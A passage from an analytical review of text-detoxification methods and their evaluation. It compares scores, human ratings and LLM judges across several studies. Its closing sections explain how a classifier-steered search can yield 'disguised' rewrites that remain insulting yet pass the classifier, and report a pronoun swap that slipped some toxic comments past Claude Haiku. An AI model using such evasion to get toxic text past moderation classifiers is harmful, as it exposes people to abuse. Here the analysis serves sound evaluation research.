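If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. A perplexity ratio below 1 means the rewrite is more predictable than the original. *TIGTEC* suggests GPT-2 as the language model and averages the results. Bhan and colleagues use Gemma-2B, a newer model, and take the median because a few texts have extreme values, so the two papers' ratios are not comparable either.

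A rewrite can be predictable without being good. Toxic posts are often full of slang and misspellings, so a bland sentence in standard English can easily get a ratio below 1. On film reviews, Polyjuice had the best ratio of the methods tested, although it changed 72% of the words.

### Why small edits score well

Ideally, a measure of content preservation would compare the rewrite with only the non-toxic meaning of the original. That meaning doesn't exist as a separate text, so most evaluations use the whole toxic sentence. An exact copy of that sentence then gets a perfect score, and removing toxic meaning lowers the score. "That idea is stupid and won't work" will probably score higher than the version with "flawed", because it keeps the contempt as well as the criticism.

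The organisers of TextDetox 2025 tried to reduce this problem by also comparing each rewrite with a human one. If $s$ is the toxic source, $g$ the generated rewrite and $r$ the human reference, their similarity score is

$$S = w\cos(s,g) + (1-w)\cos(g,r),$$

where each cosine compares two sentence embeddings. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, set $w$ to 0.4.

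We can use the competition's results to check how much this helps. Let $\rho$ be the similarity between the source and the human reference. A copy of the source scores $0.4 + 0.6\rho$, and the reference itself scores $0.4\rho + 0.6$. In English, Dementieva and colleagues report averages of 0.892 for copies and 0.928 for references, which both fit $\rho = 0.82$. If the score used only the source, as it did in 2024, references would average 0.82 and copies would score 1. The new formula puts the references ahead, but only by 0.036.

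Copying still beat every competing system on English similarity. The table compares this score with the output of a language model that the organisers trained on human judgments of whether two texts have similar meanings.

| English rewrites | Similarity score | Trained judge: content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.928 | 0.960 |
| Copies of the toxic sentence | 0.892 | 1.000 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.882 | 0.768 |
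| Fine-tuned mT0 | 0.872 | 0.965 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.802 | 0.963 |
| o3-mini, zero-shot | 0.768 | 0.995 |

The similarity score ranks o3-mini last, well below deletion, but the trained judge rates o3-mini as nearly always keeping the content and deletion as often failing to. The judge also rates o3-mini above deletion in Spanish, by 0.912 to 0.882. In German, Arabic and Hindi, deletion scores higher on both measures. A low similarity score alone therefore doesn't show whether a rewrite is a faithful paraphrase or has lost content.

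Similarity scores favor counterfactual methods over generative ones. A counterfactual method that replaces one token at a time and stops early will keep a high similarity score almost automatically, while a generative method scores lower whenever it rephrases something harmless, even if the meaning stays the same. CF-Detox has a further advantage because its search objective includes the same kind of embedding similarity that Bhan and colleagues later use to evaluate it. Small edits are also useful because they preserve the writer's wording, but edit distance already measures that.

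Human ratings of meaning could show how well CF-Detox's high similarity scores reflect preserved meaning, but Bhan and colleagues asked their five annotators to rank the rewrites only by toxicity.

### The TextDetox joint score

The TextDetox joint score is the average product of non-toxicity, similarity and fluency:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i\,S_i\,F_i .$$

The non-toxicity score $N$ starts from the judge classifier's probability that a text is non-toxic, here called $q$. Since 2025, it has also depended on the source and the reference:

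$$N = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } q(g) < q(s),\\ 1 & \text{if } q(g) \ge q(r),\\ q(g) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A rewrite that is more toxic than the source gets 0, and one that is no more toxic than the human reference gets 1. PAN, the workshop series that hosts the competition, explains in *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025) that the second rule exists because even human rewrites may not be perfectly non-toxic, so a system shouldn't have to do better. The second rule also means the human references always get full marks for non-toxicity, which makes their joint scores harder to beat.

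The fluency score $F$ comes from XCOMET-lite, a compressed version of a model for rating machine translations. It takes the source, the rewrite and the reference as input. The previous year's competition used ChrF, as PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024) describes. ChrF counts the short runs of characters that a rewrite shares with the reference, so a fluent rewrite in different words could score badly.

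The next table works through two rewrites of the familiar example, with invented scores.

| Rewrite | $N$ | $S$ | $F$ | Product | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That idea is flawed and won't work | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.727 | 0.90 |
| That idea is and won't work | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

The clumsy deletion is slightly less toxic and slightly closer to the original, but it is ungrammatical. Multiplying the scores penalizes that one weakness heavily, whereas an ordinary average would leave the two rewrites fairly close. The better rewrite wins only because of the fluency score. Without that score, the deletion would win by 0.90 to 0.81, and it would also win if the fluency model had given it 0.81 instead of 0.60.

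Averaging the products is different from multiplying the averages. Suppose a system produces two rewrites. One is a pleasant remark about the weather, with $N=1$, $S=0$ and $F=1$. The other is an unchanged insult, with $N=0$, $S=1$ and $F=1$. Both products are 0, so the joint score is 0, which is correct for a system with no usable output. Multiplying the averages, which are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, would instead give 0.25.

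The gap is much smaller in real results. GPT-4's English averages multiply to 0.703, and its joint score is 0.708. But the top two systems in 2025 were only 0.0002 apart, so how the score is calculated could change their order.

A joint score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Copying the toxic sentence unchanged scores 0.353 in English and 0.461 in Amharic. The Amharic score is high partly because the judge classifier gives the unchanged sentences an average non-toxicity score of 0.73.

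### Do the scores agree with people?

*TIGTEC* acknowledges that its automatic scores don't guarantee that people will understand the texts, and recommends experiments with human readers. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues compared automatic and human scores for a large number of detoxification models in *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*. They found only a weak correlation, which varied with the type of model. The automatic scores also tended to be less reliable for better models, which researchers most need to tell apart.

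Protasov and colleagues carried out a larger comparison using human ratings from TextDetox 2024. Twenty systems had rewritten toxic sentences in nine languages, with 100 originals per language, and native speakers rated 16,600 pairs of an original and a rewrite. The ratings worked as follows:

- **Toxicity:** raters chose the more toxic text, or neither. The rewrite got 1 if the original was more toxic, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
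- **Content:** raters said whether the two texts had similar meanings, which gave 1 or 0.
- **Fluency:** raters judged each text separately as fluent, partly fluent or not fluent. The rewrite got 1 if it was at least as fluent as the original, and 0 otherwise.

A rewrite can score well on these questions without being good. One that turns a vicious insult into a mild one gets full marks for toxicity, and a garbled rewrite of an equally garbled post gets full marks for fluency. So even if a measure agreed perfectly with these ratings, that wouldn't prove that its high scores indicate good rewrites.

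Protasov and colleagues then measured how closely automatic scores followed the ratings. They also tested language models as judges, including GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and two DeepSeek models.

| Aim | Best automatic measures | Where a language model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | XCOMET models | Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Ukrainian |
| Content | No clear winner | English, Russian, Spanish |
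| Toxicity | Classifier with the 2025 rules, except in English | Every language except Chinese |
| Joint score | New formulas, with or without similarity | Russian, Spanish |

ChrF was a poor measure of fluency, with little or no correlation with human ratings in seven of the nine languages. The joint score that included it was the worst of those tested in every language. But ChrF did about as well as sentence embeddings at measuring content.

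Adding the source to the similarity score made little difference. Compared with using the human reference alone, the combined formula was slightly better in English, Spanish and Ukrainian and slightly worse in five other languages. Protasov and colleagues still prefer it because it takes the source into account, but the correlations only weakly support that choice.

In Chinese, English, Spanish and Ukrainian, the joint score followed human ratings slightly better when it left out embedding similarity. This may be because XCOMET compares the rewrite with both the source and the reference, so it already captures some of the similarity in meaning. In Arabic, German and Hindi, leaving out embedding similarity made the score clearly worse.

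The 2025 task page says that COMET models showed "perfect correlation" with human ratings of fluency. The nine-language study contradicts this, because a language model outperformed XCOMET-lite in four languages, which would have been impossible if XCOMET-lite's correlation had been perfect.

### Language models as judges

To train and test their own language-model judge, Dementieva and colleagues split the human ratings into 12,279 training pairs and 4,320 test pairs. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which compares how two sets of scores rank the same items. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

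Every untrained model the organisers tested stayed below 0.35 on fluency, partly because the ratings vary so little. Of the training pairs, 11,295 had a positive fluency label and only 984 a negative one, so a judge that always answered "fluent" would be right 92% of the time while missing every bad rewrite. When the organisers tried to train models on these labels, the models learned to always answer "fluent".

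Training worked better for toxicity and content. In most languages, scores from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters were closer to human judgements than those from the other models, including much larger ones. The organisers therefore used it to score toxicity and content in their second ranking and kept XCOMET-lite for fluency. That ranking improves on the automatic one for toxicity and content but has the same weakness on fluency.

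With this judge, some systems scored higher than the human references in English, Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew. Dementieva and colleagues attribute this partly to the amount of training data available in some of these languages. But the judge scored only 100 sentences per language, so o3-mini's lead over the references on English content (0.995 to 0.960) amounts to three or four sentences, which is poor evidence that a system writes better than people do.

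A judge's accuracy can also change from one dataset to another. Protasov and colleagues compared language models and a classifier with human toxicity ratings in Russian. On the TextDetox data, nearly all the language models followed the human ratings much better than the classifier did. On an older Russian dataset, the classifier did better than both of the language models they tried.

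## Which approach gives the better rewrites?

Neither approach is best on every measure. In the main direct comparison, the counterfactual method CF-Detox stayed closest to the original texts. But it left more texts toxic than the generative method ParaGeDi on two of the three datasets, and its rewrites read less naturally on all three. The ranking is also uncertain, because MaRCo came last for removing toxicity in this comparison but first in its developers' own tests, which covered three of the same four methods.

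### CF-Detox against three older methods

Bhan and colleagues compared CF-Detox with ParaGeDi, which writes the whole sentence anew, and with CondBERT and MaRCo, which replace suspect words without checking whether a classifier's label has changed. They used 425 microaggressions from a blog, 557 posts from Social Bias Frames, a collection of offensive posts, and 662 comments from DynaHate. (The figures given earlier for the three ways of computing token importance come from other samples of the same sources, so they don't match the ones below.)

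In the table, CF-Detox uses a BERT steering classifier and KernelSHAP, and the non-toxic share is the verdict of the judge classifier toxic-bert.

| Dataset | Method | Non-toxic | Similarity | Words kept | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate | CF-Detox | 82.9% | 86.4% | 86.1% | 1.24 |
| | ParaGeDi | 89.9% | 71.2% | 31.1% | 0.43 |
| | CondBERT | 92.3% | 68.8% | 64.1% | 1.37 |
| | MaRCo | 70.2% | 68.4% | 67.8% | 0.70 |
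| Microaggressions | CF-Detox | 95.1% | 84.6% | 70.1% | 2.04 |
| | ParaGeDi | 91.6% | 78.4% | 33.0% | 0.69 |
| | CondBERT | 98.1% | 66.2% | 47.3% | 2.59 |
| | MaRCo | 82.1% | 65.2% | 66.0% | 0.72 |
| Social Bias Frames | CF-Detox | 87.6% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 1.27 |
| | ParaGeDi | 91.7% | 75.6% | 37.3% | 0.59 |
| | CondBERT | 95.9% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 1.48 |
| | MaRCo | 70.2% | 74.7% | 68.1% | 0.82 |

The pattern is nearly the same on every dataset. CF-Detox has the highest similarity and keeps the most words, CondBERT has the largest share of non-toxic rewrites, and ParaGeDi has the lowest perplexity ratio. MaRCo always has the smallest share of non-toxic rewrites.

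The differences in toxicity are large enough to matter. On DynaHate, toxic-bert labels about 113 of CF-Detox's 662 rewrites toxic, compared with 67 of ParaGeDi's and 51 of CondBERT's. CF-Detox is 7 percentage points worse than ParaGeDi on DynaHate and 4 points worse on Social Bias Frames, so Bhan and colleagues are generous to CF-Detox when they describe the two as similar on toxicity.

CF-Detox beats ParaGeDi on the microaggressions by about 15 texts out of 425. But when Bhan and colleagues steered the search with a DistilBERT classifier instead of BERT, the lead shrank to a single text. CF-Detox also had to change more of the words on the microaggressions, 30% compared with 14% on DynaHate, and it roughly doubled the perplexity of the text.

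### How much is the similarity lead worth?

CF-Detox leaves more insults in place than ParaGeDi on DynaHate, which raises its similarity score, so some of its lead in similarity could come from failed rewrites. That share must be small, though, because CF-Detox leads by 15 points, and ParaGeDi's average similarity would have risen by only about 2 points if another 7% of its rewrites had been exact copies of the originals.

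CF-Detox's lead is more likely to come from stopping early than simply from replacing words instead of rewriting sentences. CondBERT also replaces words, but it replaces every word above its threshold, and its similarity is no higher than ParaGeDi's on any of the three datasets. If stopping early does explain the lead, checking the label after each edit is useful mainly for deciding when to stop.

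Even a large lead in similarity can't show that CF-Detox preserves a text's non-toxic meaning. Bhan and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about this. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, they report that counterfactual generators remove toxicity while "better preserving the non-toxic meaning". In the abstract of the final version, published in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on explainable AI, they claim only "competitive results in toxicity mitigation".

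### Fluency and model size

CF-Detox makes text less predictable on every dataset, while ParaGeDi and MaRCo make it more predictable. Bhan and colleagues attribute part of this difference to model size. CF-Detox fills in masked words using a DistilBERT model with 66 million parameters, whereas MaRCo uses BART models with 139 million and ParaGeDi uses a T5 model with 220 million. Bhan and colleagues expect that a larger masked language model would make CF-Detox's rewrites more natural.

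Model size may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. CondBERT uses a BERT model with 110 million parameters, according to *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, and its perplexity ratios are higher than CF-Detox's on all three datasets. How a method rewrites text probably matters too. ParaGeDi keeps only about a third of the words, so it can replace slang and misspellings throughout the text with standard English. CF-Detox leaves most of the text alone, including any errors, and its new words have to fit with the words around them.

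For the same reason, ParaGeDi's very low ratio of 0.43 on DynaHate isn't clearly an advantage. A commenter who wants to keep their own voice may prefer a rewrite that is no smoother than the original. Bhan and colleagues didn't try CF-Detox with a larger gap-filling model, so we can't tell from their results how much is due to model size and how much to the method.

### People and the judge classifier disagreed

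Bhan and colleagues also gave five annotators 20 texts from each dataset and asked them to rank the four rewrites of each text by toxicity, with ties allowed. All five had a master's degree in data analytics or machine learning. They worked from a written definition of toxicity as violent, aggressive or offensive language that may target a person or a group.

The annotators ranked CondBERT's rewrites least toxic on DynaHate and on the microaggressions, as did the judge classifier. On Social Bias Frames, they ranked CF-Detox, MaRCo and ParaGeDi about equally. On DynaHate, however, they ranked both CF-Detox and MaRCo as less toxic than ParaGeDi, while toxic-bert scores ParaGeDi as much less toxic than either, by nearly 20 percentage points in MaRCo's case.

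One possible reason is that a paraphrase can drop the words a classifier reacts to and still express contempt for the same group, which a human reader would notice. Twenty texts are too few to be sure, but the disagreement weakens the case that ParaGeDi removes toxicity better than CF-Detox, since the only evidence for this on DynaHate comes from the classifier.

Bhan and colleagues conclude that both the automatic and human evaluations support CF-Detox as a compromise between reducing toxicity, preserving meaning and keeping the text fluent. But no person rated meaning or fluency, so the evidence for the method's main advantage, its closeness to the original meaning, comes from embeddings and word counts.

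### MaRCo's developers got a different ranking

MaRCo's developers had compared their method with CondBERT and ParaGeDi a year earlier, on texts from the same three sources. They used Perspective to score toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average score on the test texts.

| Test set | Texts | Original | CondBERT | ParaGeDi | MaRCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggressions | 298 | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.172 | 0.141 |
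| Social Bias Frames | 114 | 0.344 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.186 |
| DynaHate | 2,011 | 0.578 | 0.293 | 0.323 | 0.277 |

The three methods have nearly equal toxicity scores. MaRCo has the lowest toxicity in every comparison, but its lead over CondBERT is never more than 0.016. On Social Bias Frames, all three methods are within 0.006 of one another, in a test of only 114 texts.

MaRCo won more clearly in the human evaluation. The developers took 75 texts from each dataset's validation set and 75 from its test set, and had three crowd workers judge each pair of rewrites. The workers chose MaRCo's rewrite as less toxic 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi's. The margin was larger on the microaggressions and Social Bias Frames datasets, where the toxicity is subtler, than on DynaHate.

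Workers could also flag a rewrite as ungrammatical or disfluent. They flagged nearly equal shares of each method's rewrites, at 9.3% for MaRCo, 9.7% for CondBERT and 11.7% for ParaGeDi. Perplexity differed far more, at 39 for MaRCo, 89 for CondBERT and 121 for ParaGeDi on the microaggressions. Large gaps in perplexity, including CF-Detox's poor ratios, may therefore make little difference to readers.

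### Why the two rankings conflict

The obvious explanation for the different results is that the two teams used different judge classifiers. Bhan and colleagues also report average toxicity, and MaRCo still comes last, with an average of 0.30 on DynaHate compared with 0.10 for CondBERT, so the way the teams summarised the scores doesn't explain the difference.

The two groups of human raters disagreed, so a quirk in one of the classifiers isn't a good explanation for the studies' different results. The crowd workers preferred MaRCo to CondBERT by about two to one, while Bhan and colleagues' annotators ranked CondBERT's rewrites as the least toxic on two datasets. Although the groups had different backgrounds and one of them saw few texts, the rewrites themselves seem likely to have differed between the studies.

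The choice of texts could have caused this. Bhan and colleagues used only texts that were "initially classified as toxic", while MaRCo's developers kept subtler ones. The unedited microaggressions in their test set had an average toxicity score of only 0.272 on Perspective, so a filter based on a classifier would probably have removed many of them. That would leave mostly overt insults, which suit CondBERT's fixed word weights, and fewer of the veiled remarks MaRCo was designed for. The Social Bias Frames samples must also differ, because MaRCo's developers took 206 posts in all from a Reddit forum about microaggressions, while Bhan and colleagues took 557 that annotators had labelled hateful.

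Differences in settings are another possible explanation. MaRCo's developers tried 648 combinations of settings for their own method on each of the two smaller datasets and 135 on DynaHate, and kept those that scored best on the validation texts. They tried two combinations for CondBERT. They gave ParaGeDi the settings chosen for MaRCo and switched off its final step, which picks the least toxic of several candidates. That step made little difference when ParaGeDi's own developers tested it, so the borrowed settings are a bigger concern. Bhan and colleagues don't report the settings they used for any of the three rivals.

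CondBERT may have behaved differently in the two studies. In the MaRCo study, its rewrites were closer to the originals than MaRCo's on every dataset, measured by BERTScore. In Bhan and colleagues' study, it kept fewer words than MaRCo on DynaHate and far fewer on the microaggressions. A version of CondBERT that edits more heavily would also remove more toxicity. But this evidence is weak because the two studies used different measures. CondBERT's printed examples are also in lower case, and a case-sensitive word count would treat every word that lost a capital letter as changed.

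The two studies also found opposite effects on fluency for ParaGeDi. In the MaRCo study it raised the perplexity of the microaggressions from 70 to 121, but in Bhan and colleagues' study it lowered perplexity by about a third. The borrowed settings may partly explain the difference. Bhan and colleagues' use of medians may also contribute, since a few garbled rewrites can greatly raise an average.

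So CF-Detox's rank on toxicity could change with other texts or better-tuned rivals. Its lead in similarity is less likely to change, because it is at least 6 points over every rival on every dataset.

### One language model in three roles

A more recent experiment compares small and large edits by the same model, so differences in model size cannot explain the results. Wang's system AMEND uses a Qwen language model with about 4 billion parameters in three roles. A minimal editor replaces or removes only the toxic words, a tone rewriter turns hostility into firm but civil language, and a paraphraser restructures the sentence. The same model then scores every candidate for toxicity, meaning and fluency, without being told which role produced it, and the program selects one.

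Wang tested each role alone and the three together on 100 sentences from ParaDetox, running each version three times. A rewrite passes the toxicity test if it contains no word from a list of toxic words. Word overlap works like BERTScore but counts only identical words. Wang's joint score multiplies the word-list result, the overlap with the human rewrite and a simple fluency score, so it isn't comparable with the TextDetox joint score.

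| Version | No listed word | Overlap with human rewrite | Overlap with original | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal editor | 58.7% | 0.778 | 0.901 | 0.462 |
| Tone rewriter | 75.3% | 0.710 | 0.759 | 0.539 |
| Paraphraser | 69.7% | 0.728 | 0.791 | 0.514 |
| Selection from all three | 80.0% | 0.738 | 0.798 | 0.589 |

The minimal editor has the lowest joint score of the three roles, but when the program selected among their rewrites, 157 of the 276 selections (56.9%) came from the minimal editor, 99 from the tone rewriter and 20 from the paraphraser.

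The way the joint score works explains this apparent contradiction. The word-list result is either 0 or 1, so a failed rewrite scores 0 and the joint score is

$$J = q\,m,$$

where $q$ is the share of rewrites with no listed word and $m$ is the average of overlap times fluency among those rewrites. For the minimal editor, $m = 0.462/0.587 \approx 0.79$. The same calculation gives 0.74 for the paraphraser and 0.71 for the tone rewriter. The minimal editor thus fails more often, but its successful rewrites score higher. Some of that advantage may come from easier sentences, since a small edit is most likely to succeed when the only problem is a single swearword.

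Selection combines the strengths of the three roles. It scored 0.051 above the tone rewriter (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.081). Allowing up to three rounds added only 0.006, which could be chance. In a later version, Wang has the minimal editor make one repair if toxic words remain after the first round. This version scored 0.660 on 100 new sentences, compared with 0.611 for the version with up to three rounds.

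These results favour trying a small edit first and a larger one if that fails, but the test suits small edits. Wang chose sentences containing words from a list of harmful terms, so the toxicity was mostly in individual words. Rewrites also score higher when they overlap with ParaDetox's human rewrites, which change little of the original text.

The word list is a poor measure of toxicity, too. A program that masks the listed words scores 100% on it, although its joint score is only 0.28 because the results aren't fluent. The minimal editor also isn't a counterfactual method, since it doesn't require a classifier to change its label. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the size of edits but not about CF-Detox's search.

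### A trained model on hate speech

A generative model trained on examples can stay closer to the original than ParaGeDi does. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 11,905 hateful texts from four existing datasets, then trained BART on the results. Their collection, ParaDeHate, contains 8,276 pairs. GPT-4o-mini gave no usable rewrite of the other 3,629 texts, mostly because it refused, so the test leaves out some of the worst material.

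They used a tenth of the pairs for testing, and a classifier decided which rewrites were fluent.

| Method | Non-toxic | Content preservation | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's rewrites | 98% | 0.74 | 76% |
| BART trained on ParaDeHate | 95% | 0.78 | 71% |
| ParaGeDi | 95% | 0.72 | 62% |
| CondBERT | 95% | 0.62 | 5% |
| Deleting toxic words | 65% | 0.96 | 39% |
| Copying the original | 31% | 1.00 | 47% |

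BART matches ParaGeDi and CondBERT on toxicity and beats both on the other two measures. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that detoxifiers need training data written for hate speech. Their test favors BART, which was trained on the same kind of text, while the other two weren't. But the three measures in the table don't directly reward BART for imitating GPT-4o-mini, the model it learned from, because they don't compare the rewrites with GPT-4o-mini's.

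The scores need some caution. The toxicity classifier rates 31% of the unedited originals as non-toxic, although they all came from datasets that label them as hate speech, so a 95% non-toxic rate is less impressive than it sounds. The fluency classifier rejects 95% of CondBERT's rewrites, whereas crowd workers in the MaRCo study flagged fewer than 10% of those they saw. The texts were different, but the gap is so large that the classifier is probably rejecting rewrites for something that most readers tolerate.

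The same researchers also tested how much it matters who writes the training pairs. They trained one BART model on the human rewrites in ParaDetox and another on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of ParaDetox sentences. The model trained on human rewrites preserved content better than the other (0.85 against 0.70) but was less fluent (71% against 91%). Both removed nearly all the toxicity (96% and 98%). CF-Detox's content preservation of 85 to 90% was measured on different texts with a different embedding model, so comparing it with these scores doesn't show which method would do better.

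### No test against a current language model

No published test appears to compare a classifier-steered counterfactual detoxifier with a current large language model. CF-Detox was tested against three methods from 2021 and 2023, and the largest model in any of them is a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. In the ParaDeHate test, even GPT-4o-mini scored higher than ParaGeDi and CondBERT on all three measures in the table, and much stronger models have appeared since. That test didn't include a counterfactual method.

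The closest experiment tested the reverse task. In *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Energy-based Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy*, Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to turn 300 harmless comments into hate speech to create training data for classifiers. Both methods they compared used the same small language model. Prompting it with five examples made 11% of the comments abusive, while their classifier-steered method made 50% abusive. They suspect that safeguards against abusive content held the prompted model back. Such safeguards shouldn't stop a model from writing a polite sentence, although they can make it refuse to rewrite a toxic one, so the result is a poor guide to detoxification.

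Outside toxicity, prompted models can make small edits. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), GPT-3.5 with a step-by-step prompt changed the label of 79% of film reviews, with a similarity of 0.91 to the originals. Polyjuice changed 97% of the labels but replaced most of the text, leaving a similarity of 0.25. Since Polyjuice doesn't use a classifier to guide its edits, this comparison can't show how a prompted model would perform against CF-Detox's search.

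## What happens when the steering classifier was trained on different data?

CF-Detox's steering classifier learned to recognise toxicity from one collection of comments and then guided the rewriting of texts from three others. If it misclassifies the new texts, the search can stop at a sentence that is still insulting, or keep replacing harmless words. Bhan and colleagues acknowledge the first danger, writing that a classifier that performs well only on its training data is likely to pass rewrites that are still toxic.

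### Why the classifier comes from elsewhere

Labelled toxic comments are plentiful because a rater only has to read a comment and pick an answer. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, released large sets of them for Kaggle competitions. The 2018 set has 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments, according to Politecnico di Torino's *Lab 6a NLP training tutorial* (2024). Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists 1,804,874 training comments for a later set.

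Rewriting toxic text takes much more work than labelling it, and even the English ParaDetox collection covers only 12,610 toxic sentences. The gap between labelled and rewritten data is similar in other languages. TextDetox's *Multilingual Text Detoxification with Parallel Data* lists 71,400 rows of labelled comments but only 3,600 training pairs.

A counterfactual method needs only the labels, so it can use a classifier trained on any of the large datasets. But the classifier reflects that dataset's definition of toxicity and its raters' opinions, and it may misclassify text from websites where people write differently.

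### How independent is the judge?

Bhan and colleagues trained two steering classifiers on a Kaggle dataset of toxic and non-toxic comments. The BERT version was 94.1% accurate, and the smaller DistilBERT version was 90.2% accurate. They then used the program to rewrite texts from the microaggressions blog, Social Bias Frames and DynaHate, and evaluated the results with toxic-bert.

Those accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the comments were toxic. Of the news comments Yue studied, 7.6% are toxic, so a program that labelled every comment non-toxic would be right 92.4% of the time. The accuracies were also measured on the Kaggle comments, while DynaHate consists of comments that are hard for classifiers to detect.

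Hanu trained the judge, toxic-bert, for *Detoxify*, a library of toxicity classifiers, using the comments from Jigsaw's 2018 competition. The comments come from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles, according to TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that distributes a copy of them.

Bhan and colleagues identify the steering classifiers' training data only by a link to a Kaggle upload called "imported-data", without naming the source of the comments. The upload could be a copy of the Jigsaw comments, which appeared on Kaggle and which anyone may republish, or it could be a different dataset. It is therefore unclear from the paper whether the steering classifiers and the judge were trained on the same comments.

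If the steering classifier and toxic-bert were trained on the same raters' labels, toxic-bert provides little independent check on the rewrites. The two models will tend to make the same mistakes, so a toxic rewrite that one misclassifies as non-toxic has a good chance of being misclassified by the other. Even without any overlap in training data, the models have a lot in common because toxic-bert is also a BERT model. The same concern applies to methods competing with CF-Detox, since any method trained on the Jigsaw comments would learn some of the same patterns as toxic-bert.

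Toxic-bert is also likely, Hanu warns, to label a comment containing profanity as toxic whatever its author's tone or intent. CF-Detox can't delete an expletive, so it often substitutes a milder word, such as "heck" in one of the paper's examples. When toxic-bert scores these rewrites, it may count some of the milder words as toxic, and it may also miss contempt expressed in clean language.

According to Hanu's page, the versions of toxic-bert on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, give different results from the Detoxify library. Bhan and colleagues loaded the judge through Hugging Face's software, so someone repeating the test with the library might get slightly different figures.

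### What it means when the judge rejects a rewrite

CF-Detox accepts a sentence only if the steering classifier rates it as non-toxic with enough confidence. If toxic-bert still labels the result toxic, either the search found no acceptable sentence, or it found one that the two classifiers label differently.

Bhan and colleagues don't separate the two, because they don't report how often the search succeeded by the steering classifier's own standard. Let $s$ be the share of searches that succeed, $d$ the share of accepted rewrites that the judge calls toxic, and $u$ the share of failed texts that it calls toxic. If the failed texts stay in the count, the share of texts that the judge calls toxic is

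$$T = s\,d + (1-s)\,u .$$

On DynaHate, $T$ is 17.1%, or 113 of 662 texts. If every search succeeded, all 113 are disagreements. If instead the search succeeded 92.7% of the time, as the outputs-only version of TIGTEC did on film reviews, and the judge classified every failed text as toxic, then about 48 of the 113 would be failed searches and 65 would be disagreements, and $d$ would be about 10.6%. The success rate on film reviews is a poor guide to the rate on insults, so the true split could be quite different.

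A longer search or a better gap-filling model would help with failed searches, but disagreements need a better classifier. A longer search might even create more disagreements.

Some of the rewrites that toxic-bert rated non-toxic may not be successes either. Bhan and colleagues rewrote texts "initially classified as toxic", but the paper doesn't report toxic-bert's scores for the unedited texts. If toxic-bert already rated some of those texts non-toxic, CF-Detox and its rivals would get credit for them without having improved them. The ParaDeHate test showed that a classifier can rate many unedited texts non-toxic.

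### BERT against DistilBERT

Comparing the two steering classifiers is a small test of how much the classifier's quality matters. DistilBERT had an error rate of 9.8% on the Kaggle comments, compared with 5.9% for BERT. On the microaggressions, CF-Detox lost nearly all of its lead over ParaGeDi when it used DistilBERT instead of BERT. The judge rated about 14 more of its rewrites as toxic, a difference of roughly 3 percentage points.

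The obvious explanation is that a less accurate classifier stops the search at worse sentences, but the BERT version may also have done better because it resembles the judge more closely. A judge of a different design, or a few human raters, could have shown which explanation is right.

This comparison shows little about the effect of changing the training data, because both classifiers were trained on the same Kaggle comments. Bhan and colleagues didn't test that effect, which would require training two classifiers of the same design on different datasets and using each to steer rewrites of the same texts.

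### How a search finds the classifier's mistakes

A classifier's accuracy is an average over ordinary comments, which differ from the sentences a search produces. The search tries many variations of a sentence and keeps the ones the classifier scores as least toxic, including some that it misclassifies.

Suppose that none of the candidates actually removes the insult, and that the classifier wrongly passes 1% of such sentences. If its mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ candidates gets through would be

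$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}.$$

That risk is 1% for a single rewrite, about 10% for ten and 87% for the 200 candidates in one round of CF-Detox's search. The real risk is probably lower, because candidates that differ by one word tend to be classified the same way. The limit of 50 likely fillers per gap also excludes much of the unusual text that classifiers mislabel. Even so, an error rate that is small in an ordinary test can matter a great deal in a search.

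Whether an accepted edit is a real detoxification or an adversarial example depends on how readers judge it, as the survey by Wang and colleagues explains. Combining the readers' judgement with the classifier's gives four possible outcomes.

| | Readers find it non-toxic | Readers still find it toxic |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier accepts it** | Detoxified | Disguised |
| **Classifier rejects it** | The search changes more than it needs to | The search rightly continues |

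CF-Detox can't distinguish the two outcomes in the top row. When two candidates get the same probability of being non-toxic, the search picks the one closer to the original, which may keep more of the contempt.

Yue tested a simple version of the disguise by applying a fixed rule that changed "you" to "they", and made similar changes to related words, in 1,000 comments that crowd raters had called toxic. Claude Haiku flagged 74.0% of the originals but only 65.1% of the edited versions. Changing pronouns was enough to get roughly one in eleven of these comments past Haiku, even though an insult aimed at "them" is usually still an insult, if a somewhat less confrontational one.

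Changing pronouns seems to affect trained classifiers much less than it affects Haiku. When Yue changed "they" to "you" in harmless comments, Haiku's flag rate rose by about half, while the flag rates of seven trained classifiers, each tested at two cut-offs, changed by between −0.6 and +2.7 percentage points. But trained classifiers still have some of this weakness. When Yue set the Detoxify classifier to flag as many comments as the crowd did, it flagged 2.6% of harmless comments without a "you" and 8.4% of those with four or more. If the judge has the same weakness as the steering classifier, an unnecessary change of pronoun will improve both scores.

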